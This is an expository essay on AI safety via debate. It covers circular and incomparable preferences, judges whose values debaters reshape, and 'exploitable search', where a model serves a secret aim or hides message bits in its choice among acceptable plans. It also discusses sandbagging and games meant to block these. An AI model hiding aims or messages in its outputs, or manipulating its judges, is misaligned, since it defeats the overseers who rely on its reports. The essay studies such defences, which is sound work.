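Computer scientists have formalised disputes in which people accept the same facts but reach different conclusions. *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) gives a standard form for an argument about action: in circumstances R, do action A, which brings about new circumstances S, achieving goal G and promoting value V. An opponent can challenge any part, for example by denying that A would lead to S or by pointing out that A damages some other value.

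Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009) explain in *Abstract Argumentation and Values* how to work out which arguments survive. Each argument promotes a value, and each audience ranks the values. An attack on an argument fails if the audience ranks that argument's value above the attacking argument's value. Factual arguments can fit the same scheme if every audience has to rank truth first.

The Sunday question then looks like this:

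1. Alice: the shop loses customers by closing on Sundays. Opening would bring them in and add $12,000 a year. This promotes income.
2. Bob: opening would take two parents away from their children on most Sundays. The shop should stay closed. This promotes family life.
3. Alice: the two employees could have Mondays off instead, so they would lose no time with their children.
4. Bob: their children are at school on Mondays.

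The fourth argument is factual, and both debaters accept it, so it defeats the third for every audience. The first and second arguments attack each other. If the owner ranks income above family life, Bob's attack on the first argument fails and she should open. If she ranks family life higher, she should stay closed. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it survives under every possible ranking of the values, and subjectively acceptable if it survives under at least one. Bob's remark about Mondays is objectively acceptable, but the two arguments about what to do are only subjectively acceptable.

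This suggests that honesty could stay well defined if the debaters argued about conditional claims, such as "someone who puts family life above income should stay closed". That claim is right or wrong given the facts, so if one debater gets it wrong, the other can expose the error. The owner would then rank family life and income herself, so the debate would no longer help her with the part she finds hardest.

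A ranking is also a crude description of what people want. An owner who puts family life first would have to stay closed even if Sundays brought in $1 million, because the framework as described doesn't account for amounts. Most people would open at some figure. To represent that, the debaters would have to ask how much income would make up for a year of Sundays, which the owner may never have thought about.

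### A judge whose preferences run in a circle

The owner's ranking at least gives a consistent answer. A judge who compares options two at a time may not have a consistent ranking at all. Suppose a traveller cares equally about warmth, an easy journey and quiet, and prefers whichever of two destinations does better on more of them. She rates three destinations as follows:

| | Warmth | Easy journey | Quiet |
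|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Bali | Hawaii | Alaska |
| Second | Hawaii | Alaska | Bali |
| Worst | Alaska | Bali | Hawaii |

She prefers Bali to Hawaii for the warmth and quiet, Hawaii to Alaska for the warmth and the journey, and Alaska to Bali for the journey and quiet. Each comparison is sensible, but together her preferences run in a circle.

If Alice speaks first, she loses whatever she proposes, because Bob can always name a place the judge prefers. He answers Bali with Alaska, Alaska with Hawaii, and Hawaii with Bali. The verdict depends only on who spoke second, so it doesn't help anyone decide where to go. Training cannot improve Alice's opening, because every opening does equally badly.

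Irving and colleagues suggest three remedies for when the speaking order gives one side an advantage. The judge can watch two debates, with the order reversed in the second, and decide who did better overall. With circular preferences, each debater wins the debate in which it speaks second, so the result is a draw. If the judge gives scores, the disadvantaged side can receive extra points, as the second player does in Go, but then the size of the bonus decides who wins, rather than the destination. Finally, both debaters can speak at the same time. Choosing a destination then becomes a table game of the kind Kovařík and Carey describe, with the same structure as rock-paper-scissors.

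Suppose Bob names Bali with probability b, Hawaii with probability h and Alaska with probability a. Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. On average, Alice gets:

- h − a by naming Bali, which beats Hawaii and loses to Alaska
- a − b by naming Hawaii
- b − h by naming Alaska

The game treats both sides alike, so Bob's strategy is optimal only if none of these is above zero. That requires h ≤ a, a ≤ b and b ≤ h, so all three probabilities must be equal. Each debater therefore names each destination a third of the time. They name the same one in a third of debates, and each destination wins in two ninths. The traveller learns nothing from the winner, because chance alone determined which pair she compared.

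How often trained debaters recommend an option is a poor measure of how much the judge likes it. Suppose the traveller's verdicts vary from day to day, so that she picks Bali over Hawaii 90% of the time, Hawaii over Alaska 60% of the time, and Alaska over Bali 60% of the time. At equilibrium, the debaters name each destination in proportion to the winning margin between the other two. These margins are 80 percentage points for Alaska and 20 each for Bali and Hawaii, so the debaters name Alaska two thirds of the time and Bali and Hawaii a sixth of the time each. Yet against one of the other two destinations picked at random, Bali would win 65% of the time and Alaska only 50%.

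*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) analyses the same structure in a training method that treats the choice between two responses as a game. When three options form a circle, the equilibrium gives each of them a positive probability. But if one option beats every other in a direct comparison, the only equilibrium is to choose it every time, even if the remaining options form a circle. Suppose the traveller adds Costa Rica, which comes second on warmth, on the journey and on quiet. It beats each of the other three destinations on two counts out of three, so both debaters would name it despite the circle among the others.

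If no such option exists, the most honest thing a debater can do is point out that the comparisons run in a circle. That may help a single traveller. Once she sees that her way of comparing destinations can't pick one, she may decide that warmth matters most and choose Bali. The debate would then have helped her form a preference that no debater could have been right about beforehand.

### Majority panels

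Irving and colleagues listed a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as a possible remedy for belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already believe. Irving and Askell support the idea with Condorcet's jury theorem. If each judge is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than a single judge. On factual claims about little-known technologies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that weighted voting raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of the panel methods significantly helped AI judges.

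The theorem assumes that the judges' question has a correct answer. Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, also discovered what can go wrong when it doesn't. Imagine three friends planning a trip. One cares only about warmth, one only about the journey and one only about quiet, so each column of the table above is now one friend's ranking. Each friend's preferences are consistent, but two of the three prefer Bali to Hawaii, two prefer Hawaii to Alaska, and two prefer Alaska to Bali.

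The panel has the same circular preferences as the confused traveller, so Bob again wins whenever he speaks second. Holding further debates doesn't help, because the last destination to enter always wins. Alaska wins if it faces the winner of Bali against Hawaii, and Bali wins if it faces the winner of Hawaii against Alaska. Whoever sets the order of the debates therefore chooses the holiday.

These circles are not very common in small cases. Three judges can rank three options in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a circle, which is 5.6% if all are equally likely. The share rises with the number of options, and a debater who can propose new ones has a reason to look for circles. Pointing out the circle is also less useful than it was for the single traveller, because none of the friends has made a mistake and so none has a reason to reconsider.

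A panel could rank all the options together instead of judging them in pairs. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss a system that does this, the Habermas Machine. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts perhaps 32 statements that the group might share, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the rankings with a voting rule such as the Schulze method, which compares the sizes of the majorities and can often pick a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In experiments, participants endorsed the resulting statements more than statements written by human mediators.

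No voting rule can break the tie between the three friends without favouring a person or a destination, because their rankings are symmetrical. But the Habermas Machine also searches for new candidates. For the friends, such a search could find Costa Rica, which is nobody's first choice but would beat each of the other destinations by two votes to one. Two debaters who are each allowed to defend only their opening proposal are less likely to find it.

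### Options that cannot be compared

A judge may also have no preference between two options without regarding them as equally good. Suppose the traveller can't choose between Bali and Alaska. If the two trips were equally good, a $50 discount on Alaska would make it the better one. If she still can't choose after hearing about the discount, the trips were not equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and many conclude from it that some options are incomparable. Others reply that the traveller may just be unsure which trip she prefers.

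Alice could use this test to support a claim that the question has no confident answer. The 2018 rules let her win with such a claim only if she justifies it. Irving and colleagues describe how she might do so in a game that could last longer than the debate. Suppose a debate allows 100 moves, and Alice says that this is too few to settle who would win the game. She then plays to delay the end while Bob plays to win quickly. Bob refutes her claim if he wins within 100 moves; otherwise, she has shown that the debate is too short to settle who would win.

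A longer debate could settle the question in that game. It would not settle the choice between Bali and Alaska if they are really incomparable, because the traveller already knows everything relevant. The 2018 rule treats both situations alike, even though the person who has to choose should consider gathering more information in the first and may as well toss a coin in the second.

The rule also depends on debaters pleading ignorance neither too often nor too rarely, and this balance is hard to check. Irving and colleagues note that people would notice if debaters did it too often. People might not notice the opposite failure, in which Alice gives a confident answer when she should have admitted that there wasn't one, and Bob can't win by pointing this out. A judge who dislikes indecision would train debaters to sound confident.

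Debate can still be useful when some options are incomparable. Suppose the traveller prefers both Bali and Alaska to Ohio but can't rank them against each other, and Alice loses only if Bob names a place the traveller strictly prefers to hers. Alice would lose if she proposed Ohio but could win with Bali or Alaska. The debate therefore rules out Ohio and leaves Alice to choose between the other two.

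People can also disagree about what to do after a justified "no confident answer". Irving and Askell suggest that when a question turns on disagreement between people, an AI system should choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or leave the matter to further human deliberation. They believe inaction is usually a safe fallback for long-term safety, but admit that it is sometimes impossible, as when a driver whose brakes have failed has to steer left or right. In the shop, inaction means staying closed on Sundays, which is what Bob is arguing for. If the owner always falls back on inaction, Bob can win by persuading her that family life and the money cannot be compared, without having to show that family life outweighs the money.

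### Informing the judge or changing her

Suppose the owner would accept the loss of the employees' Sundays for anything over $10,000 a year. Opening on Sundays would gain her $12,000, so she should open. Bob can reverse the decision either by proving that the gain is only $9,000 or by making her feel guilty enough to require $13,000. He gets the same verdict and the same reward in both cases.

If Bob misled the owner about a fact, such as the $9,000, she may find out from later sales. But if he changes what she cares about, she will judge the result by her new values and probably be content with it, so neither she nor the developer will see any sign of a mistake.

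Alice can push in the opposite direction, but nothing ensures that the two efforts cancel out. If guilt moves people more than money does, debaters who train on thousands of judges will discover this, and whoever has the better opportunity to use guilt will tend to win. A commenter on an online forum, where UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had posted a plan for using debate, thought two superhuman debaters were more likely to end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" than to convey difficult truths. Someone replying from the institute's side was uncertain but argued that recursive debate should make honesty more likely to win, because a debater can lose over a single manipulative move and cannot hide it among many claims. That protects the owner only if she recognises an appeal to guilt as manipulation when Bob makes it and Alice objects.

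Irving and colleagues proposed keeping statements short, so that a debater would need several to manipulate the judge, giving the opponent a chance to warn the judge in between. This seems to protect better against a sudden attack than against a gradual change in what the judge cares about, in which no single statement looks suspicious.

However, a ban on changing values would go too far. Irving and colleagues wanted to know whether debate could move people away from wrong moral views, and the résumé experiment would count as a success if it made judges less prejudiced. An owner who had never thought about her employees' children may also be glad that Bob mentioned them. Even in this simple case, it is hard to say whether Bob informed her or changed her values, because he told her a fact she already half knew and it came to matter to her.

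Tessler and colleagues report that groups were less divided after using the Habermas Machine. The participants may have understood each other better, or they may have given way to a well-written statement, so measuring the change doesn't settle the question either.

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust may become less biased once the debaters reveal the bias, but one who enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed will train the debaters to confirm them. Irving and Askell suspect that a threshold of ability separates the two cases, but don't know which side of it most people are on.

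### Aiming at considered judgement

One response is to aim for what the judge would conclude after careful reflection rather than her first reaction. The owner might endorse a change of mind that came from thinking about her employees' lives and reject one that came from skilful manipulation of her guilt. Irving and Askell recommend moving in this direction by asking people which option they prefer in light of a particular argument, not only which they prefer. They treat debate as a way to approximate reflective equilibrium, the view a person would reach after such reflection.

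The result of reflection may depend on the order in which the owner hears the arguments. Suppose she accepts a new argument only if it fits with what she has already accepted. If Bob speaks first, he may convince her that some things, including a parent's Sunday, are not for sale, and Alice's $12,000 will then seem irrelevant. If Alice speaks first, she may point out that the owner and her staff already put a price on family time, since the owner pays extra for evening work. Bob's principle will then seem exaggerated. Either way, the owner reaches a thoughtful position that further argument doesn't change, so "what she would want after reflection" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the order.

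A cautious protocol could let Alice claim the support of considered judgement only if no order of the arguments would lead the owner to decide to stay closed. Bob would look for such an order. But ten arguments can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and the owner cannot forget Bob's principle and hear Alice's first. The debaters would have to use other people, or a model of the owner, to find out what she would have concluded after hearing a different order. For many questions, the result would probably be that her considered judgement is undefined.

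The discussion below UK AISI's post presenting *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) focused on this problem. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use, and this one concerns an AI system that does AI research inside the company that built it. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers and excludes questions that involve value judgements.

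Wei Dai, a writer on philosophy and AI safety, worried that debates would raise kinds of questions that judges had never considered. Judges might then answer in confusion or need a lot of time to reflect philosophically. Dai added that human philosophy is path-dependent, since people readily accept wrong ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. In Dai's view, groups may still make progress over time, but the process seems fragile and might not survive strong outside pressure, which debaters trained to win would apply.

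Geoffrey Irving, who worked on both the original proposal for debate and the safety case, broadly agreed with the concern but was more optimistic. He compared imperfect philosophical theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works over a wide range. Dai objected that nobody can say formally where a philosophical theory stops working. Irving answered that people have some sense of where they have tested a theory. Even if the judges cannot follow a better theory, the debaters could convince them that a question lies beyond the limits of the old one. The system would then decline to answer and so lose some capability, which Irving acknowledged would be a serious problem if competition demanded perfect answers.

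Another commenter distinguished questions whose ground truth takes a lot of computation to find from questions where "there is literally no ground truth". The commenter expected the first kind to cause trouble for debate, but sooner in technical subjects than in philosophy. In the commenter's view, the second kind includes ethics and decision theory, and calls for people to weigh their intuitions against each other and discover what they want to do. The commenter shared the worry that humanity could lose most of the value of the future by deliberating badly about such questions, but considered it "totally orthogonal" to making debate work in the technical sense.

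The two problems are separate only if someone can sort the questions in advance, and even the safety case does not fully do this. In it, the research system debates whether a proposed step is "the right next action", and a second system helps developers prioritise research directions. Two researchers could agree about the likely result of every experiment and still disagree about which to run first, because one cares more about preventing rare disasters and the other about fixing everyday faults.

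## Hidden aims in the choice among acceptable plans

Suppose the two researchers do agree, and would accept any of eight experiments as the next one. An AI system that picks one of the eight gives them what they asked for, but it also makes a choice they left open, possibly for a reason they don't know about.

Factual questions leave less room for hidden aims. There are six primes below 16, and a debater that gives any other number can lose. A practical request usually describes what would be acceptable and leaves the rest undecided. The traveller who wants somewhere warm, for under $2,000, within three weeks, hasn't mentioned airlines. Alice can bring one airline a customer every time by always recommending a place it serves, and the traveller still gets a good holiday. The airline is a free parameter, a feature of the plan that the judge's standard leaves undecided.

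Bob has no objection that counts, because every destination meets the traveller's standard. Even if the rules let him propose a better plan, Alice can still choose among the destinations that tie for best.

Information theory gives a way to measure Alice's freedom. A choice among eight equally good plans can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because each plan could stand for one of the eight possible sets of answers to three yes-or-no questions. A hundred such choices can carry 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of text, and all hundred plans would be acceptable. If Alice draws the plans at random, her choices carry no information, because they don't depend on anything she knows.

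Alice could also use this freedom for an aim that doesn't involve sending a message. Suppose that for each trip, one of the eight acceptable plans uses a particular airline. Random choices would pick that airline on about 12 or 13 of the hundred trips, but Alice could pick it on all of them. Someone who compared all hundred trips would notice if they thought to check the airline. But plans have many other features, so they might not know which to check, and each debate covers only one trip, so no single debate would show the pattern.

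### The exploitable search problem

*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025), a post from UK AISI, calls this the exploitable search problem. In its example, a research team asks an AI system which experiments to prioritise. Each piece of advice is sound, but the system consistently fails to mention things the team has overlooked. The team could spend months on worthwhile experiments and never run the one that would reveal a fault.

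In the formal version, an agent answers each request x with an output y and earns a reward R(x, y) between 0 and 1, which stands for everything the developers know how to reward. Its average reward stays within a small margin ε of the best that an efficient agent can achieve. Within that margin, the agent may pursue one of two goals: maximising a secret reward S, or using its outputs to pass on extra bits z unrelated to the request. Pfau and Irving care mainly about S, but z is easier to work with because nobody has to specify the secret aim. Roughly, if the outputs can carry little information about z, the agent will also struggle to pursue S. A solution would be a training game whose approximate equilibria block one of these goals while keeping the average reward within ε of the best achievable.

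A commenter objected that the research example is really sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. If the judge could recognise the overlooked problem once someone pointed it out, advice that mentions it would beat advice that doesn't, and debate should help because Bob can point it out. The commenter thought the harder case was an output that does well on everything people can check but also does harm too subtle for them to recognise even after a good explanation. A reply from the authors' side added another hard case, in which harm builds up over many steps that each look fine alone.

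Bob can expose a hidden aim when it makes the chosen experiment worse for the judge in a way she can recognise. Debate reaches its limit when all eight experiments are equally good as far as anyone can tell, because Bob then has no disadvantage to show her.

### Why ordinary randomness is not enough

If someone can list the acceptable plans, the traveller can pick one at random. Alice could then influence the result only through the list. But open-ended tasks rarely allow a complete list. UK AISI expects the number of valid solutions to grow exponentially with the length of the request. A program with 1,000 places where either of two versions of the code would work has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ acceptable forms.

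Developers can train for variety instead. An entropy bonus rewards a system for spreading its choices, and GFlowNets, a family of methods, are meant to make a system pick each solution with a probability proportional to its reward. A system at the exact optimum of such a method could not use its choices to serve a hidden aim. Pfau and Irving expect that systems won't reach that optimum in most cases, and a system that falls short of it can add variety that does nothing for safety, such as new names for the variables in a program. Alice could likewise word her recommendation in many ways and still choose the same airline.

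Another technique, from theoretical computer science, uses a random hash function to turn each solution into k random-looking bits. The rules accept only solutions whose bits are all zero. When k is 3, about one solution in eight passes, so Alice has to choose from those that happen to pass. But a complex solution may leave her thousands of bits of freedom, and no efficient method can find a solution that passes when k is that large. Trial and error would take about 2ᵏ attempts.

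### A game that rewards unpredictability

Pfau and Irving propose a zero-sum game between two systems, crediting the idea of controlling randomness through a game to David Dalrymple. Neither system has to argue. For each request:

1. Bob fixes a classifier, a rule that flags some outputs as "evil", and doesn't show it to Alice.
2. Alice gives her output.
3. If the classifier doesn't flag it, Alice wins.
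4. If the classifier does flag it, Bob wins only if he can produce an unflagged output that scores about as well.

Bob may label anything "evil", such as every trip that includes a museum. The fourth step stops him from flagging everything, because he would then have nothing to offer. It also protects Alice when he flags something that every good plan needs. The game must still be combined with the ordinary reward for quality, because the third step would let Alice win with any unflagged output, however poor.

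With eight acceptable plans, Bob does best to flag seven and leave one unflagged, chosen at random. Alice then wins one time in eight, whichever plan she recommends. She also has to choose at random, because Bob can exploit any preference she shows. If she recommended Bali half the time and each of the other seven places one time in 14, Bob would always flag Bali, and she would win only one time in 14.

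Pfau and Irving derive an equilibrium for players with unlimited computing power, when every plan is either acceptable or not. In it, Bob leaves a single acceptable plan unflagged, and Alice picks uniformly at random from all the acceptable plans. Her choices then carry no hidden message and serve a secret aim no more often than they would by chance.

A randomly chosen plan can still be bad. To bound how often this happens, Pfau and Irving assume symmetric solutions, meaning that near every bad output there is a good output with a similar visible reward. For example, a bad plan might be a good plan with a subtle flaw, which someone could remove without making the plan look worse. If every bad plan has a good partner, at least half of the acceptable plans are good, and Alice's random choice is bad at most half the time.

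The bound of one half holds only if each bad plan is paired with a different good plan. If there are five subtle ways to spoil the same good plan, five of the six acceptable plans are bad, even though each has a good one nearby. Pfau and Irving leave "near" undefined and call the bound a weak goal to start from. A full definition would have to exclude cases like this.

Even a bound of one half would make a hidden aim unlikely to succeed if it depends on many choices. Suppose the aim requires a flaw in each of 20 plans, and each plan independently has at most an even chance of containing one. The aim then succeeds at most about once in a million attempts. The bound protects much less against an aim that one bad plan could achieve, so the proposal is meant for low-stakes settings.

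With unlimited computing power, the game leads to the same result as perfect entropy training. Pfau and Irving hope the game will be easier to train in practice if Bob may use only classifiers that a short prompt can describe. An output would count as flagged if a language model assigns it a lower probability with Bob's prompt than without it. A short prompt can describe trips with a direct flight, but not an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain nothing from useless variety of that kind. For the program with 1,000 open choices, ten binary digits are enough to identify any one choice, while the complete versions are far too many to list. If short prompts can describe every property that matters for safety, training could be exponentially faster than with an entropy bonus on individual words. Bob would miss an aim that takes a long description, because his prompts must be short.

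The game also depends on Bob actually opposing Alice. If he shares her hidden aim, the two could hold back during training, so that training never explores the choices that would work against that aim.

### Can the game make a good system worse?

A commenter thought the game could make harmful recommendations more likely, because Bob can invert a classifier. Suppose one of the eight plans is harmful but looks as good as the rest, and Bob has only two classifiers, one that flags the harmful plan and one that flags the seven harmless ones. If Alice always recommends a harmless plan, Bob uses the inverted classifier and wins by producing the harmful one. At equilibrium Alice recommends the harmful plan half the time. Choosing at random would recommend it one time in eight, and a well-meaning Alice would never recommend it. The commenter saw no way to reduce the rate from a half to nearly zero.

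One reply was that if a system sampled outputs in proportion to their reward, almost all of them would be good, so a system that always behaves well is already close to the equilibrium. This reply works in the example if Bob can leave any single plan unflagged, because Alice then spreads her choices over all eight. The commenter answered that the reply depends on ideal randomness, which the restriction to short prompts was supposed to make unnecessary.

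The authors' side then argued that most short prompts have nothing to do with safety. Bob would mostly target harmless habits if Alice were well-behaved, such as always drawing on the same research paper, but if she had a hidden aim, he would choose classifiers that are hard to satisfy while pursuing it, so she could not easily pursue it across many requests. Harmful properties also differ from their inverses, because an output with many harmful properties at once would probably look bad, whereas an output can easily lack all of them.

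This reply distinguished three goals for the game: keeping Alice from settling into a narrow range of answers, stopping her from pursuing one side aim across many answers, and making every kind of harmful answer rare. It described the first two as likely to be fairly achievable, but expressed doubt that the assumptions needed for the third would hold for flaws planted in code. The reply therefore concedes much of the objection for any task where one bad output could do serious damage.

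Randomising can also be the wrong response when the judge's standard is incomplete. The traveller may have left out the airline because she doesn't care, or because she didn't think of it. If she would care once she thought about it, Alice should ask her. If she has thought about Bali and Alaska and cannot compare them, a random choice at least prevents Alice from deciding by her own preference.

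### Staying close to what people would do

The commenter's favourite alternative was to keep the system close to human behaviour. Partway through a task, a person takes over and continues as effectively and safely as possible. A model learns to predict these continuations, and training penalises the main system for departing from them. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ P(y) log₂ (P(y) / Q(y)),

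where P(y) is the system's probability of giving output y and Q(y) is the predicted probability that a person would. If people would choose each of the eight plans equally often, always choosing Bali costs Alice log₂ 8 = 3 bits, exactly what her free choice could carry. Always choosing a plan that people would pick one time in a thousand costs about 10 bits. The penalty therefore bears hardest on plans that people would find strange, while the game treats all acceptable plans alike.

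The authors' side first took this for another penalty on wording, but withdrew that criticism after reading the details. They were still concerned that the method ties the system to human ability and needs a continuing supply of human demonstrations. They allowed that it might be the better method if sufficiently capable people were cheaply available. The research-advice example shows a further weakness, since people continuing the work may overlook the same things as the team, and a system that imitates them would then leave those things out too.

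*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows another difficulty. The KL penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced system when it keeps the system close to a Bayesian model's predictions of a trusted person's behaviour, rather than to the behaviour itself. The commenter's proposal also relies on a model's prediction of what people would do.

A strong penalty can also reduce performance. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a model picks up an unwanted trait from training data. Increasing the weight of a KL penalty tenfold reduced the rate of misaligned responses from 26% to 4%, but increased the loss of task accuracy from 0.7 to 12.3 percentage points. A penalty aimed at the trait itself reduced the rate to about 6% with no loss of accuracy. However, using that penalty requires knowing which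 trait to look for, and the randomisation game is designed to avoid this requirement.

### Evidence so far

No test of the game seems to have been published by December 2026. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists questions on which the institute knew of no earlier work, including a simple benchmark for exploitable search and comparisons of GFlowNets, entropy methods, KL penalties and games. In the discussion of the original post, the authors' side said a persuasive test would be to train a model to imitate code with security flaws, train it further with the game, and see whether the rate of flaws returned to normal within a reasonable number of steps.

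Experiments with simpler games suggest that language models are poor at randomising unaided. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested models on games such as rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent who knows a player's pattern can exploit it. Alignment-trained models tended to be easier to exploit than the base models they came from.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) used matching pennies with unequal prizes, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Across six models, an opponent fitted to half of a model's choices earned 16% to 56% more than the equilibrium payoff against the other half. When the models had access to a randomiser, the opponent's gain fell below 14% for all of them and was no longer distinguishable from zero for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Training on the game might teach models to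 randomise better. However, a randomiser can only choose between options that Alice has already thought of.

There is also little direct evidence of how often models exploit free parameters. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed instances. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. An evaluator would also find little to confirm as sabotage if a model pursued a hidden aim only by choosing among acceptable recommendations.

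*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) argues that AI systems doing safety research could produce convincing but badly misleading assessments even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. Randomising among acceptable answers wouldn't help, because people would have misjudged which answers are acceptable.

### A correct verdict with a second purpose

A debater can choose which arguments to make even when the question has one right answer. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice, one of the debaters, can show that it is unsafe while selecting evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a view about who is to blame, which was not part of the debate.

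They call their framework strategic interactive oversight, and it treats a debate as a channel of communication as well as a check on a claim. The task objective Φ measures what the protocol is supposed to reward, which here is winning. The latent objective Ψ measures some other effect of the debate. Alice maximises

Φ + λΨ,

where λ is the weight she gives to the other effect, while keeping her expected task performance at or above an acceptable level γ. She doesn't have to break a rule or cause a wrong verdict. She only needs several ways to win that differ in their other effects.

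A correct answer can reveal information beyond the answer itself, even when nobody has a latent objective. Holland and colleagues describe searching a list in which one half holds three times as many correct answers as the other. A random search returns an answer from the fuller half three times in four, so the answer is also evidence of which half is fuller. A system that can choose where to search can make its answers reveal more while still giving only correct ones.

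Their main result concerns doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice states a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small errors. Suppose she shifts all her estimates slightly up or down, depending on the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question. If the size of the shift, Δ, is less than 1/(16d), where d sets the judge's precision, an honest Bob can almost never challenge her successfully. When the correct answer to the debated question is "yes", Alice's chance of winning is within roughly 1.3 percentage points of what it would be without the shift.

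Over T rounds, the information the transcript reveals about the unrelated question grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until nothing remains to reveal, which for a yes-or-no question means at most one bit. The proof assumes that every step is uncertain. It also counts information the judge doesn't notice, which matters if someone else later reads or reuses the transcript.

Even in the easiest case, d is 150, so the lean must stay below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, Δ²T takes about 5.8 million (2,400²) rounds to reach 1. By comparison, one free choice among eight plans can carry 3 bits. The theorem proves that accurate estimates and a correct verdict don't rule out a second purpose, but it measures only the slack in Alice's numbers. Her freedom to choose which true evidence to present, as in the bridge debate, probably matters much more.

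Rewarding Alice for accurate estimates might not stop her, because the latent objective could be worth more to her than the reward. Holland and colleagues instead let Bob make a second kind of challenge, in which he claims that her estimates have been biased in one direction over the last W rounds. The judge then samples all of those steps again and averages the signed differences from her estimates. This reveals a consistent bias because honest errors fall on both sides and tend to cancel out. Alice wins at least 60% of the time if her reporting is unbiased and the correct answer is "yes", and at most one time in 150 if her bias is 1/(d√W) or more.

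When d is 150, the window must cover 256 rounds to catch a lean of 1/2,400. The judge must sample each round about 44 million times, or about 11 billion times in all, compared with 20 million for an ordinary challenge. Catching a lean half as large takes a window four times as long. The debaters do no extra sampling in each round, so the added work falls on the judge, even though debate is supposed to save the judge effort. The guarantee also covers only a steady lean in Alice's estimates. In the bridge debate, every piece of evidence could be accurate, in which case the check would find nothing wrong.

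## From a winning argument to an action carried out

After a debate, someone still has to turn the verdict into behaviour. A developer can use the verdict to train the debaters, which later act without debating. A person can also hold a debate when making a decision and treat the result as advice.

### Training a system or advising a person

Suppose a developer trains a purchasing assistant for shops. The verdict in each of 100,000 training debates slightly changes which purchases the assistant tends to recommend. When a shop owner later asks whether to buy an oven, the assistant answers without a debate, although Irving and colleagues noted that such a system could simulate one first to strengthen its answer. People can judge some of the training debates, and a second model can learn to predict their verdicts on the rest. That model can be weaker than the debaters if, as the method assumes,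 judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random mistakes to cancel out over the course of training, although examples constructed by Lechner and colleagues show that they may not. A consistent mistake is worse, because the assistant will repeat it to every shop. An owner who holds a single debate about one oven, by contrast, suffers the full effect of any mistake, random or consistent. But she can question the debaters, notice that they have left something out, or ignore the verdict.

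The difference matters most when a question has no correct answer, such as whether to open on Sundays. If the owner asks for advice, her verdict for opening reflects her own preference after hearing both sides, and she can change her mind next month. If a developer trains the assistant on the same verdict, it learns to favour income over family life when it advises other owners, who may have other priorities and will never hear Bob's side.

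### One debate for each action

A robot or purchasing agent takes a series of actions, and it often can't choose the next one until it has seen the result of the last. For such systems, Irving and colleagues proposed holding one debate per action and treating each debate as an independent game. The debaters may remember earlier debates, but this shouldn't change optimal play, because the game is zero-sum and neither debater can gain by conceding one debate in return for a favour in the next.

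The alternative is a single debate about the whole plan before the agent does anything. The judge can then consider how the steps fit together, but a complete plan has to cover every possible result. If the agent takes ten actions and each of the first nine can turn out in two ways, the plan must specify 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 actions, of which the agent will carry out ten. Debating each action only when the agent is about to take it requires ten debates. A plan that ignores most of these possibilities is shorter, but when something unexpected happens, the agent will have to improvise actions that nobody has debated.

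Debating one action at a time can go wrong even if every verdict is reasonable. Suppose the owner has $10,000 to equip the second branch, and the agent considers three purchases in this order:

| Purchase | Cost | Extra profit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Display fridge | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| Coffee machine | $3,500 | $2,500 |
| Payment system | $3,500 | $6,000 |

Each item costs less than half the budget and would pay for itself within two years, so Alice wins all three debates. Together the items cost $11,000, which is $1,000 more than the owner has. Nobody lied, and each verdict was a sensible answer to the question of whether the item was worth its price.

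To prevent the overspending, the judge needs to know the budget and what the agent has already spent. After the fridge and the coffee machine, $2,500 remains, so Bob can win the argument against buying the payment system by quoting the balance. The branch then stays within its budget but has bought the two least valuable items. They bring in $5,500 a year, while the fridge and the payment system would have brought in $9,000.

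The judge therefore also needs to know what the owner still has to buy. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, uses a suitable standard in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). He values an action by what would follow if the system took it and then behaved well at every later step. With $6,000 left after the fridge, buying the coffee machine leads to at most $5,500 a year, while skipping it can lead to $9,000, so Bob wins the debate about the coffee machine. But the debaters now have to argue about the best way to spend all the remaining money, which repeats most of the debate about the whole plan. Alice could also defend a risky purchase by describing perfect later steps that the agent may never take.

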